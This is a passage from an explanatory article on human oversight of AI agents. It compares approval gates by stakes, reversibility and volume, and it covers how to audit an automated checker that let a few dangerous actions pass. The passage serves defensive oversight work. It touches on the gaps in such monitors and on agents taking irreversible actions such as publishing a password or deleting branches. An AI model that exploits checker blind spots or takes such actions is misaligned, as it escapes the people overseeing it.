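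Passi and Singh ask companies that build agents to let users click part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also want clearer controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and displays that suit the task and the user's expertise. A beginner may need a short summary and an alert, while an expert on a risky task may need the detailed record. Tracing a result to its source would save time, provided the record comes from the software that ran the steps and not from the agent.

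Their advice to organisations that use agents is more demanding. Before adopting an agent, an organisation should secure access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent review after a failure. It should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include unsound methods as well as security breaches. Reviewers need time and authority as a recognised part of their job, and teams and the wider organisation should carry out their own reviews. These recommendations come from fieldwork and interviews, not a trial, but some of them address causes of failure that training can't fix, such as a supplier refusing to share a log.

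### Dividing the work

Employers can divide reviews between people and software by how much harm an action could do, whether it is reversible, or how many actions there are to review. The human reviewer's job is different under each method.

| Divide by | What the person does | What training must cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Approves the few actions that could do serious harm | Investigating a case thoroughly, holding to a refusal, stopping the agent | Approval becomes a habit again if the list grows |
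| Reversibility | Approves what nobody can undo, and inspects the rest afterwards | Recognising permanent effects, finding faults in finished work, restoring earlier versions | People can't undo damage that they don't notice in time |
| Volume | Sets the checker's rules and audits its results | Writing clear rules, interpreting error rates, designing planted cases | She loses practice with individual cases |

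*RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, describes assigning review according to the stakes. An agent must stop and get a person's digital signature before it transfers money, deploys code or opens sensitive data. The signature proves who approved the action, but not that they understood it. The person must also be able to stop the agent if the approval was a mistake. In a preview of ISACA's 2026 poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, so training for these reviewers should include timed practice at halting an agent.

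Anthropic's design decides what to check partly by whether an action is reversible. Actions that change nothing, or that a user can easily undo, generally go ahead without a check, and the rest go to the checker. This reduces interruptions, but "reversible" needs a careful definition. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but she can't undo the exposure of a password that the agent has published.

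*The Authority Gap*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, favours dividing the work by volume, with people auditing the rules that govern agents instead of individual transactions. Its example is a defence manufacturer that relies on someone to spot a 0.05-millimetre deviation in a 10,000-line log. People plainly can't do that reliably, but auditing the checker isn't easy either. In the earlier example, the checker allowed about 99,500 actions, 11 of which were dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of the 11, so the auditor would need planted cases to learn how much the checker misses.

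Stakes and reversibility together are a good basis for deciding who reviews an action. An automated checker can review actions that would do little harm or that people could quickly undo, while fixed limits block the agent from anything it never needs, such as the payroll. A person then approves only actions that are both serious and permanent, such as deleting 39 colleagues' branches from a server with an old backup. Someone should also audit the checker, because a fault in it affects every agent at once.

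Under this arrangement, most developers would need only a short course on telling an agent exactly what it may do, judging its plans and finished work, and responding when the checker blocks something. The few people who approve serious and permanent actions would do the longer exercises. Someone who gets three such requests a week won't stay skilled through the job alone, so her employer has to set aside time for practice.
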